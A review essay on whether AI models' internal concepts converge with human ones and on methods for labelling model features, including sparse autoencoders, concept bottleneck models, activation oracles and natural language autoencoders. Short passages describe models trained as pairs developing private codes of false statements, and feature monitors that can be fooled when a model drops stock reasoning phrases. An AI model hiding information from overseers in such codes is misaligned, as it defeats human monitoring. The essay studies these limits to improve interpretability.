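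Hewitt and colleagues accept that models and people had more in common as models progressed from barely coherent paragraphs to poetry and code. But they argue that the gap between them seemed to narrow because models were approaching human ability from below. A model that surpasses people may do so by using concepts that people lack, as AlphaGo perhaps did with move 37.

They also cite inputs that affect models and people differently. For example, changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer. The model then separates two cases that people would group together, and people can't easily reason about why.

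This is an argument, not an experiment, and neither point is decisive. A calculator outperforms people at addition without having a new concept of it, and a superhuman model might likewise apply familiar concepts more accurately. Sensitivity to a meaningless word may be a fault that better training removes. Still, the reasons for convergence apply more strongly to models than to people. If large models converge on the best representation for many tasks, human concepts may not be close to it, because human brains have their own limits and evolved for particular needs. In that case, models could become less like us as they converge.

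### How to compare two representations

Researchers compare two networks by looking at how each arranges the same inputs, much as Kawakita and colleagues compared patterns of colour similarity. Comparing activations number by number doesn't work, because the networks may produce different numbers of activations and may encode the same information in different places.

One measure checks whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours. Suppose an image network receives *n* pictures and a language model receives their captions. If *N*ᴬ(*i*) and *N*ᴮ(*i*) are the *k* items closest to item *i* in each model, the score is the average over all items of

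|*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*.

If the three pictures closest to a ferry show a yacht, a harbour and a lighthouse, while the three closest captions describe a yacht, a harbour and a train, the ferry scores ⅔. Two unrelated models would score about *k*/(*n* − 1) on average.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, also uses the amounts of similarity. Let *K*ᵢⱼ be the similarity between inputs *i* and *j* in one network and *L*ᵢⱼ their similarity in the other, after adjusting both tables so that every row and column averages zero. Then

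CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²).

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) equals 1 when one network's table of similarities between items is a multiple of the other's. Two networks can give every item the same neighbours and still have a CKA below 1, just as two maps can place the same towns closest together but show different distances between countries.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did better on a range of tasks were more alike. They then compared image networks with language models on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, with *k* = 10. Better language models agreed more with the image networks, but the score reached only 0.16, which is about 16 times chance and far below 1. They left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

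### Tests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Larger networks can score higher on similarity measures without sharing more. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that longer activation lists raise CKA even between unrelated representations. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. Doubling the depth of both networks from 12 to 24 layers raises the number of pairs from 144 to 576.

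To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that pictures and captions no longer matched, and recalculated the best score many times. This gave a threshold *τ* that chance alone would exceed at most 5% of the time. A score *s* above the threshold becomes

(*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*),

and anything lower becomes zero. A CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 would become 0.20. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement.

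In a small collection, however, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest to a particular car may be the only other car. Among millions, the nearest picture in an image network may show a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption in a language model may name the same make. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between pictures and text for the ten nearest neighbours (*k* = 10) fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. The overlap between pictures and text held steady when *k* grew with the collection to stay at 1% of the items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

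Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, which could explain the difference. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. The trend with language ability also weakened. Recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests agreed with image networks less than the earlier trend predicted.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that convergence isn't limited to neighbours. The study linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of connections, called a minimum spanning tree. More capable models agreed more about which items were linked, but the trend flattened as the link lengths were required to match more closely. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so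 the trees mostly repeat the neighbour result.

Shi and colleagues also question the correction that Gröger and colleagues used. In one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85, partly because it adjusts the best score across all layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the correction didn't reverse the trend, so they consider convergence in the overall arrangement an open question. They attribute at least part of the collapse in large collections to comparing ten neighbours over ever shorter distances. This effect doesn't explain why the collapse was so much smaller for pairs of the same kind, so there seems to be a real difference in detail between pictures and text.

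Some similarity between models may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a representational similarity score (CKA) of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Networks of similar design can arrange inputs similarly before any training. Trained models may still share learned concepts, but a high CKA score alone doesn't show that they do.

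Changing a model's activations gives more direct evidence. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found the direction in each model's activation space that most increases the model's tendency to produce a given word. They used some words to fit a rotation from one model's directions to another's, then tested it on other words. Between language models, the rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map, which could also stretch and skew the space.

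The rotation also worked between text and pictures. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" in a language model trained only on text, rotated it into a model that handles pictures, and added it to that model's activations for a photo of a dog. The second model then output "elephant". Similar transfers worked with image classifiers trained without text, though people had chosen their categories. The method starts from words or named categories, so it can't reveal a concept that has no name. Elephants and dogs also belong to broadly different categories, so the models could still differ on finer distinctions.

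*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what models are converging to. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that claims of convergence can't be assessed until they specify what counts as the same representation. It also argues that two models may match on one set of inputs and differ on others. So far, the evidence supports convergence on broad categories better than on fine distinctions.

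### Comparing models' object concepts with people's

Researchers often compare models with people by asking which of three objects is the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains how the choice depends on context. A tomato and milk might go together as foods if the third object is a table, but if the third object is wine, milk might go with the wine because both are drinks.

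From millions of such choices, researchers can estimate a list of numbers for each object, where each number says how strongly the object has some property. If *x*ᵢ is the list for object *i*, the chance of pairing *i* with *j* and leaving out *k* is

exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ) / [exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ) + exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ₖ) + exp(*x*ⱼ · *x*ₖ)].

If the dot product is 2 for the tomato and milk and 0 for the other two pairs, the table is the odd one out about 79% of the time. Researchers name each property, or dimension, by looking at the objects that score highest on it. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists "food-related", "animal-related", "red" and "circular or round" among the dimensions behind human choices.

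Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million of these choices about 1,854 objects from AI models. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which could also process pictures. The choices yielded 66 dimensions that people could interpret, and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgments. The dimensions also corresponded to activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. Du and colleagues describe the models' representations as similar to human ones but not identical.

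Two dimensions can share the label "animal-related" and still cover different things. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, checked for such mismatches by comparing people's choices with those of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They inferred the network's choices from its activations and obtained 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The two sets of object similarities correlated at 0.55. The best-matched dimensions correlated at 0.80, and the rest less strongly.

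The network's animal dimension was very low for some pictures of animals and high for some pictures of cages and mesh. Its string dimension also included things that weren't string-like. People's dimensions mostly concerned what objects are, while more of the network's concerned how objects look, or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which was trained with captions. The network and people often made the same choice based on different dimensions.

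These results support the prediction by Hewitt and colleagues that concepts which seem shared will prove different when examined carefully. But VGG-16 is old and learned only to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, so it is weak evidence about current models. Later language models also don't fully match people's concepts. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), representations from LLaMA3-70B predicted people's odd-one-out choices, but less well than the 67.67% ceiling estimated from how often people agreed with each other. Some of the differences were in dimensions that depend on sight.

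Some of this gap probably comes from what the models can learn from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people's ratings of about 4,442 words. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 resembled people closely on matters such as emotion but less so on the senses and movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its training on images. This fits the convergence view, which predicts closer agreement as models and people share more information.

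Models and people may also differ in how much detail they keep. Grouping robins, penguins and ostriches as "birds" compresses three words into one but loses the differences between them. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Chen Shani and colleagues found that people and language models compress information differently, even when their outputs are similar.

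Differences can show up in ordinary writing too. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared posts by AI agents on Moltbook, a site that imitates Reddit, with Reddit posts on the same topics. The agents and people connected the topics with partly different ideas, especially in emotional support communities, but with very similar ideas when discussing consciousness. The agents' owners could tell them how to write, so some of the differences may not come from the models.

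### Human concepts in a chess model

Lomasov and colleagues looked for human concepts at different depths of a chess model that plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible continuations. The model has 18 layers and 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Using positions that experts chose to illustrate six ideas, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away), they trained probes to recognise each idea from the activations in layers 2, 5, 10 and 15.

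Their most successful method looked for a concept vector *v* such that

*v* · *z*₊ > *v* · *z*₋

for as many pairs of positions as possible, where *z*₊ comes from a position with the concept and *z*₋ from one without it. It also favoured vectors that used few activations. Guessing would satisfy the inequality half the time. The other methods were logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a concept is present, and a small neural network that read a whole layer at once.

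The probes recovered some concepts with up to about 85% accuracy in early layers, but accuracy was typically 50 to 65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model starts with human-like concepts and shifts towards "alien" ones that are better for choosing moves.

They also tested whether the probes still worked on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Memorised openings are then of little use, though the same strategic ideas apply. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. These are the results for concept vectors trained on standard chess:

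| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

The paper's summary gives a drop of 10 to 20% across all methods, but its detailed results show drops of about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. Training the probes on both kinds of chess raised accuracy for pawn play in the centre to 86.9%, but that test also included standard positions. Probes trained and tested only on Chess960 did worse still on some concepts, perhaps because they had so few examples.

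Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the model relies on memorised patterns. But they trained the probes on standard chess too, so the probes may have picked up patterns that don't carry over to Chess960. The model also plays Chess960 much worse, closer to amateur level. Since the drop occurs where the model is weak, we can learn little from it about whether superhuman ability produces alien concepts.

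### Alien concepts or different encodings

A human concept may be present in a deep layer in a form that the probe can't read, so a weak probe result there doesn't show that the model has an alien concept. Suppose a position has a knight outpost whenever exactly one of two activations is high. The rule is simple, but no single direction separates those positions from the others. The small neural network could in principle have found such a rule. It did worse than the concept vectors, but it may have had too few examples to learn from, since its input for each position was 79 lists of 1,024 activations, or about 81,000 numbers.

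The model may also use a concept and then discard it. For example, a chess model's early layers might use the concept of a knight outpost to evaluate a move, while its later layers keep only the evaluation.

A strong result in an early layer doesn't show that the model uses the concept either. Early activations still closely resemble the board input, which may be all the probe needs to locate the outposts. Training the same probe on an untrained copy of the model would help check this, because high accuracy there couldn't come from training the model.

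To test whether the model has and uses a human concept, researchers could strengthen that concept in the activations and see whether the model's moves change as a chess player would expect. If the concept is only encoded differently, a simple translator fitted on some positions should also work on unfamiliar ones, as Murphy and Brostow's rotation worked on new words. To show that the model has an alien concept, researchers would need to find a grouping of positions that cuts across human concepts and predicts the model's moves better than they do.

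### What would settle the disagreement

The most informative study would compare people with models whose ability at one skill ranges from well below human level to well above it. Researchers could give strong chess players and a series of increasingly capable engines the same sets of three positions and ask which is the odd one out. The sets should include close comparisons, positions that the engines understand better than the players, and pairs that differ only in ways the players consider irrelevant. The rate at which players agree with each other would show how much agreement to expect between engines and players.

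If the engines' agreement with players kept rising towards that level, or stayed there, after the engines became stronger than any person, that would support convergence on human concepts. If agreement peaked near human strength and then fell, that would support Hewitt and colleagues, unless the fall was just a change in encoding. Researchers should also measure whether the engines agree with each other. If they agreed more with each other and less with people, Huh and colleagues would be right that models converge, but the models would not be converging on human concepts.

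Agreement could also rise because many players study with engines and have changed as a result. To test for this, the researchers would need to include players who have learned little from engines, or use judgments from before strong engines existed.

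## Describing a model's internal features in existing words

Because a description in human words may not match the feature, researchers test it on new inputs.

### From a feature to a label

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write that sparse autoencoders typically have 16,384 to 262,144 features. That is too many for people to label by hand, so language models do most of the labeling.

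*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a current version of the procedure, which uses one set of articles to write labels and another to test them. For each feature, a language model reads up to ten of the passages that activate the feature most strongly and up to twenty more from across its activation range, then writes one sentence about what they have in common. A second model receives only that sentence and some new passages, typically half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do.

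Suppose the 20 passages that activate a feature most strongly are all legal text, so it gets the label "legal language". The whole collection has 100,000 passages:

| | Legal | Not legal |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 620 | 380 |
| Feature inactive | 1,380 | 97,620 |

If we treat the feature as a detector of legal language, its precision is 62%, because 620 of the 1,000 passages that activate it are legal. Its recall is 31%, because it activates on 620 of the 2,000 legal passages. The label fits all of the top 20 passages but describes the rest poorly.

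A test with 50 active and 50 randomly chosen inactive passages would hide much of this. Only about 1.4% of inactive passages are legal, so the test would usually include at most one inactive legal passage. Someone who predicted activation for every legal passage and no others would get about 31 of the active passages and 49 of the inactive ones right, a score of 80%. If all 50 inactive passages were legal, the same person would score 31%.

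Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, find that feature labels tend to be too broad. They test the labels on passages that don't activate the feature but resemble passages that do. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also includes passages that don't activate the feature but do activate a similar one.

### How well labels score

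In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested feature labels for two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, using 100 passages where the feature was active and 100 where it was inactive. The labels scored 0.72 on average, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5. Only a quarter scored above 0.8.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.64. These figures treat the label as a predictor of the feature, the reverse of the legal example. About 85% of the passages that fitted a label activated its feature, but only 64% of the activating passages fitted the label. The labels mainly described the passages that activated the feature most strongly, which came from one or a few languages, and missed those that activated it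 more weakly.

A good score doesn't show that the model uses the feature as a unit. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people sets of sentences that scored highest on individual activations of BERT, an early language model. People found a common pattern in 80% of these sets, in 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction, and in only 14% of sets of random sentences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), which recounts the experiment, mentions one activation that got three confident but incompatible descriptions from three collections of text. Sentences that are close together in activation space tend to be alike, so the sentences that score highest along almost any direction may be similar.

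*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for newer methods. Autoencoders with directions or activation patterns held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

### Labels that fit only the strongest cases

*Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that when a feature has one dominant meaning and weaker ones, the usual methods almost always recover only the dominant one. In the legal example, the other 380 passages might all be insurance forms, and a reader couldn't tell that from the label.

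*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of labels that were too broad. A public database described one feature as responding to instructions for web development, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it. The feature responded to code in one programming language, Dart. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

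A feature can also fail to activate on examples that fit its label. Paulo and Belrose describe how a feature for words starting with L might stay inactive on "lion" because a separate feature covers that word. Kim and colleagues describe two features that divide up the vocabulary of mathematics with no clear principle. Each looks like a sensible "mathematics" feature by itself, so testing one feature at a time doesn't reveal the problem.

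### What a familiar word implies

A label can predict a feature's activations well and still mislead, because readers take the word to mean more than the tests checked. OpenAI's sentiment neuron, for example, was one of 4,096 units in a network that learned to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The researchers could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing that unit's value. The unit alone also classified film reviews as positive or negative with about 92% accuracy.

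"Sentiment" covers more than whether a review is favourable, so a reader might expect a unit with that name to recognise grief in a letter, or to distinguish a novel's sadness from a reader's delight in it. Success on reviews doesn't show that the unit can do either. "Tracks whether a review is favourable" would have been a clumsier name, but it wouldn't have implied these other abilities.

The label "reasoning" can also mislead, because a feature with that label may respond mainly to stock phrases common in written reasoning, such as "step by step" and "therefore". *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) argues that limiting an autoencoder to few active features can make a feature concentrate on such phrases and miss more varied signs of reasoning. Someone monitoring the feature might then conclude that a model had stopped reasoning when it had only stopped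 using those phrases.

Automated labels also tend to name a topic and leave out the feature's effect on the model. For example, strengthening a feature labelled "refunds" might make a model offer refunds or refuse them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports mismatches between features' labels, the texts that activated the features and the effects of strengthening them.

### One name for many features

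Several features can also share a label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other.

Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, which leaves a conditional entropy of 2.85 bits. A reader who knows the label is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely features. The experts' notes contain some of the missing detail. For example, some "plural nouns" features respond in algebra and others in scientific text.

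Some of this overlap is harmless, because the 101 features come from two models and many layers, and a model may represent plural nouns again at each layer. The experts had also labelled many features in the same area of grammar. Still, "the model uses a plural-noun feature" could refer to any of the 101 features.

The usual test can't detect the overlap because it checks each label against one feature. If two features activate on nearly the same passages, "plural nouns" will score about equally well for both. McCann proposes comparing each feature with its closest neighbours. A judge would see one passage that activates only the feature and another that activates only a neighbour, and use the label to decide which passage activates the feature. If the label fits both equally well, the judge would be right about half the time. McCann hasn't run this test, which would cost roughly 32 times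 as much as the usual one.

### Whether separate autoencoders find the same features

Researchers can train several autoencoders on the same model and data, each starting from different random numbers, and compare their features. They often count two features as the same if the angle between their directions is about 45 degrees or less (a cosine of at least 0.7).

Paulo and Belrose applied a strict version of this rule and found that two autoencoders trained on a small language model shared 42% of their features, while two trained on a larger model shared 30%. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others.

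The size of the autoencoder probably explains part of the difference. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of matching features fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 54.5% with 32,768, though the larger autoencoders also used more features at a time.

Most features in the GPT-2 study reappeared in either almost every run or almost none. Those that rarely reappeared tended to respond to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. Together, these rarer features still covered much the same region of activation space in every run. In the same way, two surveyors could describe every point in a field using different directions, one measuring north and east and the other north-east and south-east.

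An unstable feature may therefore reflect something real, but its label names only one of several ways to divide that region, even if the label scores highly. One of Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865, but the other autoencoder had no close match.

### Models that must use human concepts

Developers can avoid labelling features afterwards by making a model use human concepts from the start. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a fixed list of concepts that people have chosen, then bases its answer only on those estimates. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, use a version that takes the activations *z* of an existing network and computes

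*ĉ* = *Qz*, then *P*(yes) = *σ*(*w* · *ĉ* + *b*).

Each row of *Q* is a concept vector, *w* gives the weight of each concept, *b* is a constant, and *σ* turns the result into a probability. To tell gulls from terns, for example, the model might estimate "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape", and people could see how much each contributed.

If the list leaves out something important, the model has to answer without it. Parisini and colleagues calculate the cost in an idealised case. The best possible accuracy is

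½ + (1/π) arctan √(*s*/*u*),

where *s* is the variation in the answer's underlying score that the listed concepts can predict, and *u* is the variation they can't. If the two are equal, the best accuracy is 75%.

The loss also depends on how the missing concept relates to the listed ones. Suppose the answer depends equally on one listed concept and one missing concept, and *s* equals *u* when the two are unrelated. If the missing concept tends to rise by half a unit whenever the listed one rises by a unit, the best accuracy increases to 81%, because the listed concept partly stands in for the missing one. If the missing concept tends to fall by half a unit instead, the best accuracy drops to 65%.

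Developers can let the model use information outside the list, but then the listed concepts no longer explain the whole answer. They can also extend the list if they can find out what is missing.

### Concept frustration

Parisini and colleagues call a missing concept "frustrating" if it disrupts the relationship people expect between the concepts they have. They imagine a flatworlder who navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole, and expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both Poles at once, which makes no sense to someone without the concept of depth.

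Their test compares the signs of three similarities, each between −1 and 1. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the vectors of two known concepts, and *d* the direction of an unlabelled feature from a sparse autoencoder. The three are frustrated if

sign *s*(*q*₁, *q*₂) ≠ sign [*s*(*q*₁, *d*) × *s*(*q*₂, *d*)].

On a round Earth, the two distances oppose each other, so the left side is negative. Both distances shrink with depth, so the right side is the product of two negatives and is positive. The size of that product is the strength of the frustration, so similarities of −0.6 and −0.5 give a strength of 0.3. For each pair of known concepts, the researchers use the feature that produces the most frustration.

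This pattern of signs is logically consistent. For example, when three parties compete for votes, each party's share tends to fall as either of the others rises. Frustration suggests that a third concept would help explain two others, but it doesn't prove that either of those two is mistaken.

The result depends on how one measures similarity. The ordinary measure, the cosine of the angle between two directions, counts all differences in the activations, including those that don't affect the answer. Parisini and colleagues therefore trained an unrestricted network on the same task and used it to define

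*s*(*q*, *d*) = *q*ᵀ*Fd* / √(*q*ᵀ*Fq* × *d*ᵀ*Fd*).

Here *F* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*)*gg*ᵀ over many cases near the network's borderline between yes and no. *p* is the network's probability of "yes", and *g* describes how its answer changes as each activation changes. Two directions are similar if moving along them affects the answer in similar ways. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99, so cases with *p* near 0.5 count most.

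The researchers tried both measures on a simulated treasure hunt. A signal encoded the treasure's position, and models had to decide whether the treasure lay within a certain distance of a fixed point. The listed concepts were the two polar distances. The researchers ran 50 simulations with a round Earth and 50 with a flat one, where depth doesn't affect the distances. The task-based measure showed more frustration on the round Earth (*p* = 0.0054), while the ordinary measure showed no clear difference (*p* = 0.118). These *p*-values are the chance of a difference at least that large if the Earth's shape didn't matter. A *p*-value of 0.118 doesn't show that the ordinary measure can't detect frustration, but the measure also failed to detect it reliably in another 600 simulated datasets.

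In those datasets, frustration made concept bottleneck models less accurate. The unrestricted network did about equally well whether the missing concepts opposed or reinforced the pattern among the known ones, so the task had not become harder. The bottleneck models also estimated the listed concepts less accurately. Training rewards them for correct answers as well as correct concepts, so they may make up for a missing concept by distorting a listed one until it no longer matches what people mean by its name.

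For tests on real data, the researchers left out a concept they already knew:

| Task | Listed concepts | Missing concept |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines | Positive sentiment, negative sentiment | Strength of sentiment |
| Telling gulls from terns in photographs | White upperparts, gull-like shape | Solid wing pattern |

Positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but both increase with strength of sentiment. Among the birds, white upperparts tend to occur with a gull-like shape, while a solid wing pattern tends to occur with white upperparts but without a gull-like shape. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two (*p* = 0.0488), while the ordinary measure showed no difference.

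That result is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. It also comes from ten training runs that shared most of their data, so it is weaker evidence than ten independent runs would give. Both missing concepts already had names. If a missing concept had no name, the test could still pick out an unlabelled feature, but someone would have to work out what it meant.

### Models trained to answer questions about activations

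A language model can describe a particular activation in whole sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models to answer questions about the original model's activations. They inserted the activations into the copy's prompt and added a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" They trained the copies on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about the original model's instructions and tasks that involved predicting nearby text.

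In one test, the original model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations.

An oracle's answer can also be right without describing the model's own processing. Activations contain a lot of information about the input text, so the oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations add nothing to what a model can learn from the text.

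Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to prevent this by training oracles on questions about later steps in a model's reasoning, chosen to be hard to answer from the earlier text alone. Their oracles were less vague but still often invented details. Repeating a question helped identify reliable answers. On a secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were right. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but this happened in only 19.4% of cases.

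### Descriptions that can reconstruct an activation

Activation Oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, mostly avoid this requirement by using two models. One turns an activation *z* into a short English description, and the other turns the description back into an activation *ẑ*. The models first learn from summaries written by Claude, and are then trained to reduce the error ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖². The trained systems recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. The remaining variation might include concepts that are hard to put into words, but this measure can't distinguish them from noise.

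The descriptions have helped explain strange behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and descriptions of its activations repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

Many details in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle that didn't appear in it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% for named things and 24% for other details. Claims that recur at several points in a text are more likely to be true.

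*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that successfully reconstructing an activation from a description shows only that the description identifies the activation, not that the description is correct. Similarly, a library shelf mark identifies a novel without describing its plot.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this with an experiment that started one system on deliberately false descriptions and another on ordinary ones. After training, the first recovered 68% of the variation and the second 70%, even though 99.3% of the first system's claims were implausible. Most of its descriptions probably still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for a good reconstruction. Training also reduced the share of plausible claims in the ordinary system from 21% to 7.6%. The experiment used a small,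 older model, and Anthropic's descriptions of Opus 4.6 were much more accurate.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed individual claims in descriptions and checked whether the reconstruction changed too. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of the specific claims, though the test probably missed some. Dingeto also trained pairs of models in small artificial worlds where the truth was known. The pairs developed private codes, in which the first model made false statements that the second had learned to use. When a separately trained model did the reconstruction, the codes mostly stopped working, but true claims still helped. The signalling agents of Kondylidis and colleagues had a similar problem, which appeared only when a newcomer joined.

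Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French. This made little difference, which is evidence against codes in the choice of words. But a good translation preserves a false statement, so this test wouldn't expose the kind of code that Dingeto found.

Even with these faults, descriptions of a model's activations can reveal information missing from its answers to direct questions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. For almost every phrasing of these questions, it did better when given descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself.

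Longer training made some descriptions less useful even as reconstruction improved, perhaps because it replaced useful information with details that helped reconstruction more. Rewarding true claims near the end of training made descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout made them vague.

### Models' reports on their own states

Researchers can also ask a model directly about its internal features. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) added concept vectors to the activations of two large open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. In 80 trials without an injection, neither model reported an injected thought.

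Qwen reported an injection in about 54% of its usable answers when the injection was at the most favourable layer. But it named the right concept at most about 14% of the time at any layer. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple", regardless of the injected concept. If Qwen could partly identify the concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald found no such relationship, and concluded that the models could detect something unusual without reliably identifying it.

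The reports of detection also call for caution, because at one of the better settings, injections also made Qwen claim in 29% of its answers that it felt as though it had hands. Other studies have found more informative self-reports. In one that Lederman and Mahowald cite, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model used information the second lacked.

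### Checking a description when the concept has no name

Suppose a medical model has a feature for a pattern in blood samples that no doctor has noticed. Kim and colleagues use agreement between several labelling models as a sign that a label is reliable, but the labelling models might all call this feature "inflammation" because that is the nearest familiar term.

A better test would give one group of doctors the label and another group a set of samples that do and don't activate the feature. Both groups would sort new samples, including near misses, by whether they activate the feature. If the second group did better, the label leaves out something that people can learn from examples. If neither did well, the feature might still be meaningful but hard for people to recognise.

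Developers of a concept bottleneck model could add the unlabelled feature to its list of concepts and test the model on new patients. If its answers improved and its estimates of the named concepts became more accurate, the original list was probably incomplete. But a doctor would see an unnamed quantity contributing to the diagnosis and need some other way to judge whether to trust it.

Sentences could describe the pattern in more detail than a label, but they would need a stricter test than reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that nothing in training requires a description to rule out other accounts of the activation. One could give a separately trained model a description and several similar activations, and ask which activation the description matches. If "signs of inflammation" fitted all of them, it would be too general to pass.

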